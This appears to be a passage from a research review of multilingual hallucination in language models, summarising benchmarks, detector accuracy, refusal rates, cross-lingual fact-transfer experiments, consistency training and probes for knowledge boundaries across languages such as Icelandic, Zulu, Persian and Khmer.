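Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the pattern most people would expect. They gave five models a Wikipedia text and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. They counted anything in a model's answer that the text doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it was true. To detect hallucinations, they used a small classifier, fine-tuned separately for each language on 4,000 correct answers and 4,000 altered ones that GPT-5-mini had written. The table gives the share of answers with at least one flagged token and,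 in brackets, the share of all tokens flagged.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% (3%) | 17% (9%) | 52% (17%) | 60% (36%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% (1%) | 4% (3%) | 12% (8%) | 26% (17%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 13% (8%) | 27% (20%) |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% (1%) | 6% (5%) | 9% (7%) | 18% (18%) |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 8% (7%) | 19% (15%) |

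Every model did worst in Icelandic and best in English. The detector flagged at least one unsupported statement in 60% of the Icelandic answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, and in 7% of its English answers.

Thoresen and Smart's results differ from those of ul Islam and colleagues partly because the tasks differed. The models in ul Islam and colleagues' study had to recall facts, and could give safe generalities in languages they handled poorly. Thoresen and Smart supplied the answer, so their models only had to read it. Their Icelandic results are therefore closer to the comprehension gap that da Silva and Eicher measured than to a gap in knowledge.

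The rates also have different denominators, since some are shares of answers and others are shares of tokens. An answer counts as hallucinated if any token in it is false, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each token has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer of 10 tokens has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer of 50 tokens has a 64% chance. This may explain why Qwen3-0.6B's hallucination rate in Danish is almost as high as in Icelandic when measured by answers, but only half as high when measured by tokens. Answer length can't explain the disagreement between the studies, though, because Icelandic also has the highest rate per token.

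Thoresen and Smart don't correct their counts for the detector's precision and recall, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. They also point out that models split words in these languages into more tokens. This gives the detector more chances to flag something in each answer, but it inflates the rate per token only if false words split into more tokens than true ones.

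The Icelandic detector flagged only 18% of Cogito-Qwen-32B's answers in the table, which suggests a rough upper limit on its false-alarm rate. Even if all those flags were mistaken, false alarms at that rate would leave about 40 points of Qwen3-0.6B's 60% unexplained. Unless its answers were much longer than Cogito-Qwen-32B's, the small model did misreport Icelandic texts very often. For the 70-billion-parameter model, false alarms could explain most of the difference between 19% in Icelandic and 3% in English.

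The two studies are compatible because they tested different tasks. In one, small models answered from memory, and about the same share of their words was false in languages with much training text as in those with little. In the other, models read a supplied text and strayed from it more often in Icelandic and Danish than in English and German. Four Germanic languages are too few to establish a general link between a language's resources and these errors, but the effect in the smallest model is large enough to take seriously.

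### Errors that detectors miss

False alarms raise a language's measured hallucination rate, and missed errors lower it. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tests how detection varies by language, using texts from South Africa's government services website that professional translators had put into isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both the English and the translated text, then made the same false change in both. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. Two fluent speakers of each language checked a sample of 500 pairs and agreed with each other on about 98% of them.

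Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged 3,500 statements in each language, half of them false. The models detected up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in the South African languages than in English. Ralethe and Buys also report average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. These were about 9 points lower in isiXhosa than in English, and 16 points lower in Sepedi.

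The models were more likely to miss false statements than to wrongly flag true ones. In the other language, they missed 21.7% of the false statements they caught in English and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the true statements they accepted in English. They were best at spotting altered numbers and worst at altered names of people and organisations. Gemma 3 12B's average F1 in the four languages was 83 for numbers and 68 for names. Numbers look the same in every language, but a model has to know about a government department to recognise that a statement names the wrong one.

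Misses of this kind can reverse a comparison between languages. If 10% of a model's statements are false in both English and Sepedi, a detector that catches 80% of the false ones in English will report a rate of 8%. If it catches 23.6% fewer in Sepedi, it will report 6.1%, and the model will seem to make fewer false statements in Sepedi. Dividing each reported rate by the detector's recall corrects this only if recall is known for each language, and measuring it requires speakers who can label errors by hand.

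Detectors like the one ul Islam and colleagues built may lose less than this, because they are given a reference article, which Ralethe and Buys's models did not have at first. When Ralethe and Buys gave the models up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base before each judgement, Gemma's F1 rose from 71 to 85 in Sepedi and from 86 to 91 in English. For the weaker T0++ model, the share of errors caught in English but missed in the other language fell from 24% to 5%.

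Ralethe and Buys report that the gap with English shrank by 59.4% on average. Averaging the F1 scores they publish for each model and language gives a smaller reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. The reduction is an upper bound, as they acknowledge, because the retrieval was nearly perfect. A working system would often fetch the wrong facts or find none, particularly in a language with few documents to search.

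### Vague answers and unreliable judges

Smaller studies cover languages that the large ones omit, but their automatic checks are even weaker. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked four models 99 questions in Burmese about the disease mpox. They counted an answer as a hallucination if a language-inference program classified it as contradicting the reference answer. The rates ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the model and the prompt.

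SeaLLM, a regional model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had one of the lowest hallucination rates. Its rate stayed between 5% and 9%, but 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic. For example, a generic answer to a question about mpox symptoms might be that there are many, mainly fever and skin problems, and that one should be careful. This doesn't contradict the reference answer, so the program counts it as neutral. Vague answers therefore lower the hallucination rate much as abstention does, but they don't warn the user that the model lacks the information.

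Trivedi and colleagues also asked three models 50 questions in Armenian, with and without a passage containing the answer. Taking the passage away raised the measured hallucination rate from 30% to 42% for Gemini 2.5, and from 24% to 56% for the Armenian model HyGPT. The direction makes sense, since the models then had to rely on memory. The exact figures are worth little, however. When people checked the answers that Llama 3.1 70B gave without the passage, they found 11 true ones that the program had marked as contradictions and 11 false ones that it had marked as agreeing with the reference. It even marked "It was held in Tallinn" as contradicting the reference answer "Tallinn". (The question was where the 1980 Summer Olympics took place. The host was Moscow, and only the sailing was in Tallinn, so the answer key was wrong too.)

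Unlike these studies, *Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) asked several models the same 200 questions, most of them about India, in English and 19 Indian languages. It did not count false answers, but a large Llama model graded the factual accuracy of the replies from 1 to 5. Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.69 in English, 3.66 in Nepali, 2.69 in Bengali and 2.12 in Sindhi. GPT-4o, tested in only three languages, scored slightly higher in Hindi (4.32) than in English (4.24) and slightly lower in Marathi (4.11).

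Rohera and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more in the low-resource languages. For example, GPT-4o correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar when asked in English who edited *Darpan*, the first Marathi newspaper. When asked in Marathi, it wrongly named Kaka Mahadev Amte and dated the paper's launch to 1941 instead of 1832. But an average grade can't show how common such inventions are, because a low grade might mean a false answer, an incomplete one or an admission of ignorance, which have very different consequences for the person asking.

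### How often models decline

If models detected their weakness in a language, they should decline to answer more often in it. The closest thing to a direct count of refusals comes from *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026), which tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. Medical experts had corrected every translation. For four models from OpenAI and Google, the team counted explicit refusals, meaning replies in which the model declined to answer and gave no substantive information. Each model gave 400 replies per language.

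| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.50% | 2.00% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's 2% refusal rate in Zulu represents eight replies. GPT-5.4 declined twice in 3,600 replies, once in Portuguese and once in Japanese. The models answered almost every question in every language. The HealMed team didn't separate refusals due to ignorance from those due to safety rules, which medical questions can easily trigger, so GPT-4o's slightly higher refusal rates in Swahili and Zulu may not show that it recognised gaps in its knowledge.

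It is less clear whether these models should have declined more often. The team had a language model grade the answers of ten models from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness, safety and agreement with an expert-checked reference. The share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10.3% in English to 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. But the two models in both analyses, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, so they had little extra reason to decline there. The drop in quality came from the eight open and medical models, which the refusal counts don't cover. Not all the poor answers were false, either. In Zulu, 64% of the answers had problems with terminology and 31% were partly or wholly in the wrong language.

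Developers sometimes publish fuller counts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic's Transparency Hub*, describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 41 subjects in which the model could not look anything up and graders marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. It gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A newer model can therefore give more right answers and still give more wrong ones if it declines less often.

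Those results are not broken down by language. Anthropic has also tested models in several languages. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares accuracy in English and several low-resource languages, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on multilingual factual honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives separate figures for wrong and declined answers. It reports that the model answered 12.1% of Goldman and colleagues' questions wrongly, the lowest share of the models compared, and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%.

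The model answered 44.8% of the questions, and 27% of those answers were wrong. If the rest were right, it answered 32.7% of all the questions correctly. In the medical test, by contrast, the models almost never declined to answer. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions and the choice of model. Goldman and colleagues deliberately chose obscure facts with one short answer each, which a model either has or lacks, whereas a model can nearly always say something general in response to a medical question.

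The 55.2% is an average over 12 languages, so it doesn't show whether the model declined more often in the languages where it is less accurate. The model could have declined 30% of the questions in German and 80% in Hindi, or the same share in both. The average also doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

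## Experiments on why a fact known in one language is missed in another

A model that states a fact correctly in Persian may have read it in Persian or transferred it from English text. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the model's answers alone, but they can by controlling the training text. If they delete the Persian sentences that could teach a fact, and the model still gives the fact in Persian, it either transferred the fact from English or made a lucky guess.

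### Deleting facts from the Persian training text

Romina Oji and colleagues at Linköping University ran this experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a model that had been trained only on English, using about 60 billion tokens of Persian mixed with some English to help it retain what it had learned. Beforehand, they chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of one of them (here, Einstein), which removed 8.5% of the Persian text.

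Oji and colleagues gave the model Persian sentences with five possible endings and counted the ending it gave the highest probability as its answer. The four wrong endings were near misses. When the answer was a capital city, for example, the wrong endings included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. Near misses matter because a model can often pick an Iranian city for someone with an Iranian name without knowing anything about the person. When the researchers drew the wrong endings at random instead, the model's transfer score was ten points higher.

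The transfer score, which Goldman and colleagues introduced, is the share of the facts the model gets right in English that it also gets right in Persian. The table compares the main versions of the training, using the near-miss endings.

| Persian text in training | Right in Persian | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All of it | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| All except random sentences | 47.2% | 61.6% |
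| All except sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| All except sentences naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |

Deleting a similar amount of text at random caused no drop, so the drop to 39.9% comes from losing the facts rather than from having less Persian text. Deleting only the sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton was not enough to cause the drop, probably because the model could still learn the connection from neighbouring sentences.

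Even 39.9% overstates how much the model transferred, because it includes guesses. The model with no Persian training scored 27.5% by guessing. If the Persian-trained model guesses equally well on facts it can't transfer, it could score 39.9% by transferring only about 17% of the facts (17%, plus 27.5% of the remaining 83%). Some of its correct English answers were guesses too, so the share of known facts that it transferred is somewhat higher, but still a minority.

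Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. The score was close to guessing for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. With the Persian sentences left in, the model scored 82% on subjects with more than a million English mentions, so even very frequent English mentions were a poor substitute for Persian text about the subject.

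Of the 500 facts, 114 were about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. Their subjects had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. The transfer score was 25.0% for these facts and 41.5% for the rest. But the model picked the right English ending for only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts, about what it would get by guessing. The 25.0% is therefore based on about 24 facts, most of which the model probably didn't know in English either. This result shows that English text contained little about Persian culture for the model to learn, but it is almost no evidence of how well such knowledge would transfer if the model had it.

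Oji and colleagues tested a model with 572 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, and only one language, Persian, whose script shares no letters with English. The experiment shows that a model can recall in Persian facts it learned only from English text, but that a small model fails to do this for most facts. Nobody has repeated the deletions on a frontier model, so how many more facts one would transfer is unknown.

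### How much a text in one language teaches in another

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added facts to the training text instead of deleting them. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and trained new bilingual models on text in which each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

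accuracy in English = *a* + *b* × (English appearances) + *c* × (Arabic appearances)

The ratio *c*/*b* measures how much an Arabic text helps the model answer in English, relative to an English text. It would be 100% if the model learned equally well from both. Averaged over the two directions, it was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. By this estimate, the larger model needed about 17 texts in the other language to learn as much as from one in the language of the question. The straight line is a simplification, since the model learns less from each repetition of a fact, but an error in the fit is unlikely to be so large that the true ratio is close to 100%.

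English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else. To find out which difference matters, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. If a word was token 17 in one copy, it was token 65,553 in the other. The grammar was identical, yet facts did not transfer between the copies at all, even in a 7-billion-parameter model. Models represent each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their embeddings, the value of a text in the other copy rose to 82.7%.

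Separate vocabularies are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring between languages. Gaber and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary, while keeping Arabic grammar and word order. This raised the figure for Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6%, and a similar replacement raised the figure for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it had no effect, so the benefit comes from sharing tokens that mean the same thing. This may be why Goldman and colleagues found more transfer between languages with the same script. The name "Tobias Meister" has the same letters in German and Spanish, and so largely the same tokens, but not in Hindi. Even with the dictionary, most of the value of a foreign text was lost, so separate vocabularies are only part of the explanation.

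### Teaching a model new facts in 17 languages

Both experiments concern pretraining, whereas Wang and colleagues studied facts added later by fine-tuning. In their study, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of questions about invented facts in English but only 19% in Zulu. Besides teaching the 100 facts in English, they taught them directly in each of 17 languages, ten high-resource and seven low-resource.

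The model needed three passes through the examples to answer about 80% of the questions correctly in the high-resource languages, and eight in the low-resource ones. Its accuracy levelled off above 90% in the high-resource languages and at around 80% in the low-resource ones. Every language had the same facts and the same number of examples, so the difference can't come from how often the model saw each fact. More likely, the model learns more slowly from languages it handles less well. Still, 80% is far more than the 19% that transferred from English to Zulu. If a developer needs a model to know something in an under-resourced language, teaching it in that language seems to work much better than relying on transfer from English.

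A model that learns new text in another language can also favor a conflicting English version. Wang and colleagues taught the model contradictory facts, such as that people in 2048 track their health with genetic analytics (in English) or with wearable monitors (in a low-resource language). After learning one set of answers in English and a conflicting set in Turkmen, the model gave the English version in 70% of its answers on average, and in 90% when asked in Danish. A model could similarly repeat the error when English sources report a local fact wrongly.

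The model was also easier to mislead in low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on false answers to common-sense questions, such as that water turns into steam when it freezes. After one pass of training, it still answered about 40% of the questions correctly in English, but only about 5% in Turkmen. When they put the false answers in the prompt instead, accuracy in Zulu fell from about 80% to 40%, while the model still answered mostly correctly in high-resource languages. These tests used only 50 questions, machine-translated from English, so the exact figures are rough, but the large differences between languages are less likely to be due to chance.

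### Unstable answers

Piratla and colleagues at Google argue that when a model misses a fact in one language that it knows in another, it can usually still use some of that knowledge. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi, was established. In Hindi the model reliably gave the right year, 1992. In Hebrew it was often wrong, but over a hundred attempts the wrong years clustered around 1992, whereas guesses made with no knowledge of the organisation would have been much more widely scattered.

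They distinguish two kinds of error. In a biased error, the model prefers a different answer in the second language. In an unbiased error, it still prefers the same answer, but less strongly, so that it more often produces one of the others by chance. Suppose that the model gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ and picks answers with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*αz*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*αz*ⱼ)

where a larger *α* concentrates the probability on the answer with the highest score. A biased error changes the scores so that another answer comes out on top. An unbiased error only lowers *α*.

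Suppose there are ten possible answers, and in Hindi the model gives the right one a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally. If *α* is half as large in Hebrew, the probability of the right answer drops to 50%, but that answer is still nine times as likely as any other. Asking ten times in Hebrew and taking the most common answer, a method called ensembling, will almost always give 1992. If the error is biased, ensembling makes things worse, because it gives the wrong answer more reliably.

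If errors are unbiased, the average answers in different languages should move closer together as more answers are averaged. To test this, Piratla and colleagues put Goldman and colleagues' questions to five models ten times in each language and compared the average answer in the source language with the average in the others. To average answers written in words, they had another model turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The averages converged, and for about 90% of questions they ended up as close as correct answers in different languages normally are. On a multiple-choice test that mixed five European languages, the figure was about 95%.

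The 90% figure probably overestimates how often the model has the fact in both languages. If a model hasn't learned when something happened and guesses plausible years in both languages, its average answers will also be close together. A program that compares meanings may also score two different years as similar. A second result avoids this last problem because it uses questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can check exactly. Models that were more confident of the answer in the source language gave the same answer more often in the other languages, as expected if the error is unbiased. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports that answers vary more between attempts in lower-resource languages.

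Piratla and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by adding translations of each question to the prompt. With five translations, the share of questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in both the source and the target language rose 12 points, from 23.7% to 35.7%. Two Gemini and two GPT-5 models gained between 3.5 and 5.1 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap in accuracy between source and target languages shrank from 10.9 points to 3.1, though partly because accuracy in the source language fell slightly.

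These gains may not extend to under-resourced languages. The translations came with the test, but a real system would have to produce its own. In a smaller comparison, with facts from Hebrew or Indonesian sources and questions in one of those two languages, four of six models did worse with the translations, including GPT-5, which dropped from 46.6% to 31.0%. Piratla and colleagues caution that their analysis may apply only to languages with enough training text, and they didn't test Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba.

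### Asking in another language

Adding translations does more than average out random variation, since it also shows the model the same name in several spellings. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separated the two effects. They used general facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and compared several ways of answering:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in Bengali |
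|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6% | 44.4% |
| Reason in the language of the question | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| Translate into English, answer, translate back | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Choose a language after considering where the fact comes from | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Do the same 13 times and vote | 75.0% | 69.1% |

Voting over 13 attempts in the language of the question gave an average of 61.2%, no better than a single attempt with reasoning. Voting over one attempt in each of the 13 languages gave 72.3%. If the errors were only random variation around the right answer, voting within one language should have helped too. Switching languages evidently brings out facts that repeating the question doesn't, which suggests that many of these questions were missed because the knowledge was inaccessible in the original language, rather than merely because the answers were unstable.

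On Goldman and colleagues' questions, going through English raised accuracy by 9 points, letting the model choose a language based on the fact's origin raised it by 15, and the best method raised it by 21. In more than 44% of cases beyond those the model could already answer directly, at least one of the languages produced the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. Diskind and colleagues acknowledge that some of those right answers were luck, since the model had 13 attempts.

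Models sometimes miss a fact in English that they know in another language. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) asked four models factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 71.7% of the Chinese questions right in Chinese and 61.2% in English. Telling it to think in Chinese but answer in English recovered only about 3 of the 10 lost points. Machine translation may explain some of the loss, as it may for the similar pattern that Romanou and colleagues found.

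The two accounts are compatible if models have trouble recognising names. When Piratla and colleagues kept the question in the target language but spelled its names as in the source language, 60% to 70% of the gap closed for Gemini 2.0 models. A model that only partly recognises a respelled name would still favour the right answer, but with less confidence, and its answers would vary more. That would fit the Irion County question, where Llama 3.3 failed in exactly the languages that respell the county's name. But familiarity with the spelling isn't enough. When Oji and colleagues put the deleted names back into their Persian text in sentences that contained no facts about them, the transfer score fell from 39.9% to 35.6%.

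### Training models to answer consistently

Prompts and votes have to be repeated for every question. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tried to make the improvement permanent by changing the model's weights. They collected 58,807 facts from Wikidata and wrote each as a four-option multiple-choice question in 12 languages, including Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo-2, previously trained almost entirely on English, and Qwen-2.5, previously trained on many languages.

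They compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. DCO adjusts the model so that it distributes probability over the answers in a similar way in every language. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages. The fourth method is a version of GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each question several times and training favours the attempts that earn the most reward. In each attempt the model answers in all 12 languages, and its reward is

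*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₂ + bonus

where *r* is 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that matches none of the options. The bonus is 1 if all 12 answers are right. Comparing rewards across languages concentrates the training on facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

The table shows each model's results before training and the change in percentage points with each method. The last two columns come from a different test, in which the model had to write the answer itself.

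| Model and method | Multiple choice: Indonesian, Bengali, Swahili | Right in all 12 languages | Written answers: languages used in training | Written answers: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before | 37.5% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| SFT | +3.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +2.0 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +1.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
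| Qwen-2.5, before | 42.3% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| SFT | +5.8 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.8 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +1.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

No method was best on every measure, because each improved something different. SFT improved the models' multiple-choice performance but helped little when they had to write the answer. DCO made their choices more consistent, but it works by shifting probability between answers the model can already see, and it did not improve Qwen-2.5's written answers. CM-Align did best on written answers for OLMo-2, whose English is much stronger than its other languages and so is a good basis for training them. GRPO did best on written answers for Qwen-2.5, where English has less of an advantage. Further training on translated talks before applying these methods didn't help. By itself, that training lowered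 Qwen-2.5's written-answer accuracy by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the others.

Even the most consistent model got only 11.8% of the facts right in all 12 languages. The written-answer test leaves out Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, so the largest gains are unproven in the languages that most need them. The GRPO reward also has the side effect of penalizing abstention, because it deducts half a point for "I don't know", which matches none of the options, but nothing for a wrong guess.

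### Which remedy suits which cause

Voting, switching languages and consistency training can only bring out facts that the model already has. They suit unstable answers and inaccessible knowledge, but they can't help when the model lacks the fact. This is probably true of many of the questions that Romanou and colleagues' models failed in both languages. Voting on such a question may make a wrong answer look more certain.

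When a model lacks a fact, developers can train it on new text, preferably in the language concerned. If that text doesn't exist, or the facts change often, a system can search for the answer when the user asks. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this kind of retrieval with Wikipedia in many languages. On questions in 13 languages, plain retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B only from 26.2% to 27.6%. On a second set of questions, which includes Bengali and Telugu, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 22.7%.

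Qi and colleagues then trained the model to search first in the language of the question, then in all the other languages and then in English, stopping when it had enough information. Accuracy rose to 47.6% and 38.3%. Part of this gain comes from practice at answering such questions, since another form of search training reached 40.6% and 27.2%. The order of the searches probably matters too. The other methods did worse once the collection covered more than two languages, which Qi and colleagues attribute to contradictions between sources. They left Bengali and Telugu out of the training and report that their method still beat the alternatives in languages the model had not been trained on.

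Even with retrieval, the model still has to understand the text it is given. da Silva and Eicher found that when models did worse with an article in another language, they most often gave an incomplete version of a correct answer, not an unrelated one. False text is more dangerous, given how easily Wang and colleagues misled GPT-4o-mini in Zulu. Under-resourced languages also usually have fewer documents to search, as well as less text to train on. If the fact is in neither the model nor the documents, the system should decline to answer, which requires some sign that the knowledge is missing.

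## Whether models register internally that they do not know

A system can decline the Bengali questions it would get wrong, and answer the rest, only if some signal distinguishes the two groups. That signal may be in the model's answers, for instance in the probability the model assigns to them, or in its activations, sometimes before it generates any text. Researchers look for the signal in the activations with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from the activations.

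### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in the smaller models. Each layer represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers often take the list at the last token of the question, because by then the model has processed everything before it. If *h* is that list, a linear probe computes

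*p* = σ(*v* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight in *v*, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on questions that they have labelled, for example as answered correctly or incorrectly, and record *h* for each. A program then finds the *v* and *b* that give a high *p* for one label and a low *p* for the other, without changing the language model. To test transfer, the researchers apply the same *v* and *b* to activations from another language. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), for instance, describes training probes on Hindi or English and applying them to Hinglish, the everyday mixture of the two.

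If an English-trained probe fails in Khmer, the Khmer activations may contain no signal, or they may contain one in a different form. Training another probe on Khmer questions helps distinguish these cases. If that probe succeeds, the signal exists in a form the English-trained probe can't detect.

### Flawed questions in up to eight languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained a probe for every layer and language of several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They built three datasets:

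| Dataset | What the probe has to separate | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Questions with true and false premises | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao |
| SeaRefuse | Questions about real and invented people and things | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese |
| TrueFalseMultiLang | True and false statements | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai |

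FreshQAParallel pairs questions that have a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", with similar questions that have a false one, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" People wrote a counterpart for each question, GPT-4o translated the pairs, and linguists checked the translations. FreshQAParallel is the only one of the three datasets that includes Khmer and Lao.

For SeaRefuse, GPT-4o generated names for fictional people, places, organisations, events and works of art. The team replaced real names in existing questions with some of these. For other questions, GPT-4o wrote a short story about a fictional person or thing and then a question about it. The test set has about 1,200 questions per language, half of them answerable. Developers can also use such questions to train models to refuse, but Xiao and colleagues did not.

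Probes transferred best from the middle layers or slightly above. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst from the 3rd layer and best from the 19th. Xiao and colleagues think this is because the early layers deal with the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and the last layers prepare output in a particular language.

The transfer was incomplete even in the best layer. A probe trained on English premises classified 89% of English questions correctly but only 79% of Khmer ones, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on the other languages also did worst on Khmer, but probes trained on Khmer worked about equally well in all the languages.

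### Moving one language's activations onto another's

Xiao and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model or the probe. The simpler of their two methods, mean shifting, compares the average activations in the two languages. If μ(English) and μ(Khmer) are the averages over a set of training questions, each new Khmer activation *x* becomes

*x* + μ(English) − μ(Khmer)

With a linear probe, mean shifting adds the same amount to every Khmer question's score before σ is applied. It can therefore change which questions fall above the cut-off, but not how the probe ranks them. When it helps, the English probe must already have ranked the Khmer questions fairly well, but with its cut-off in the wrong place.

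In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised average accuracy from 53% to 76% in layer 4, but only from 85.3% to 86.5% in layer 17. Most of the benefit is thus in layers that would be a poor choice for a probe. Averages from unrelated questions in each language worked almost as well as averages from translations, so the method does not need parallel text.

The other method, linear projection, does need translated questions. Let each row of the table *X*(English) hold the activation for one English question, and the same row of *X*(Khmer) the activation for its translation. The method finds the table of numbers *W* that minimises

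‖*X*(English) − *X*(Khmer)*W*‖²

and replaces each new Khmer activation *x* with *xW*. Because there are far fewer questions than numbers in each activation, many different *W* fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest entries. In effect, it describes a new Khmer question as a mixture of the Khmer training questions and returns the same mixture of their English versions. Nobody has to label which Khmer questions are flawed.

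Projection closed nearly all of the average gap between languages. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best results were 88.2% in Khmer, using a probe trained on Malay, and 86.6% in Lao, using a probe trained on Thai. These scores probably overstate performance slightly because they are the highest among many combinations of probe and layer.

Probes trained on Khmer also did better on other languages projected onto Khmer than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projection removes irrelevant detail from the other languages' activations. The signal in Khmer activations may also be weaker, which would make any probe do worse on them.

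Finally, they fine-tuned the models to translate SeaRefuse questions, for example from Khmer into English, without showing them any answers or saying which questions were answerable. This raised the probes' average accuracy on premises by 2.3 points to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B's best layer, and by more than 10 points in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On SeaRefuse, where accuracy was already between 93% and 97%, only Chinese improved by more than half a point. Xiao and colleagues measured the effects of this fine-tuning only with probes, so their results do not show that the models gave fewer false answers or declined more often.

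All these probes detect whether a question is unanswerable, which is slightly different from whether the model knows the answer. A question about an invented person is unanswerable for every model in every language, whereas the Irion County question has a true premise and an answer that Llama 3.3 can give in English but not in Bengali. A probe that identifies unanswerable questions very well could therefore still be useless for detecting a model's ignorance. On SeaRefuse, a probe might succeed partly by recognising the kind of name that GPT-4o invents.

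### Detecting a false premise and answering well

Xiao and colleagues also compared the models' written answers to false-premise questions with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the share of correct answers for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model and prompt | English | Vietnamese | Malay | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no hint | 30.6% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
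| 7B, hint | 41.5% | 44.2% | 37.4% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
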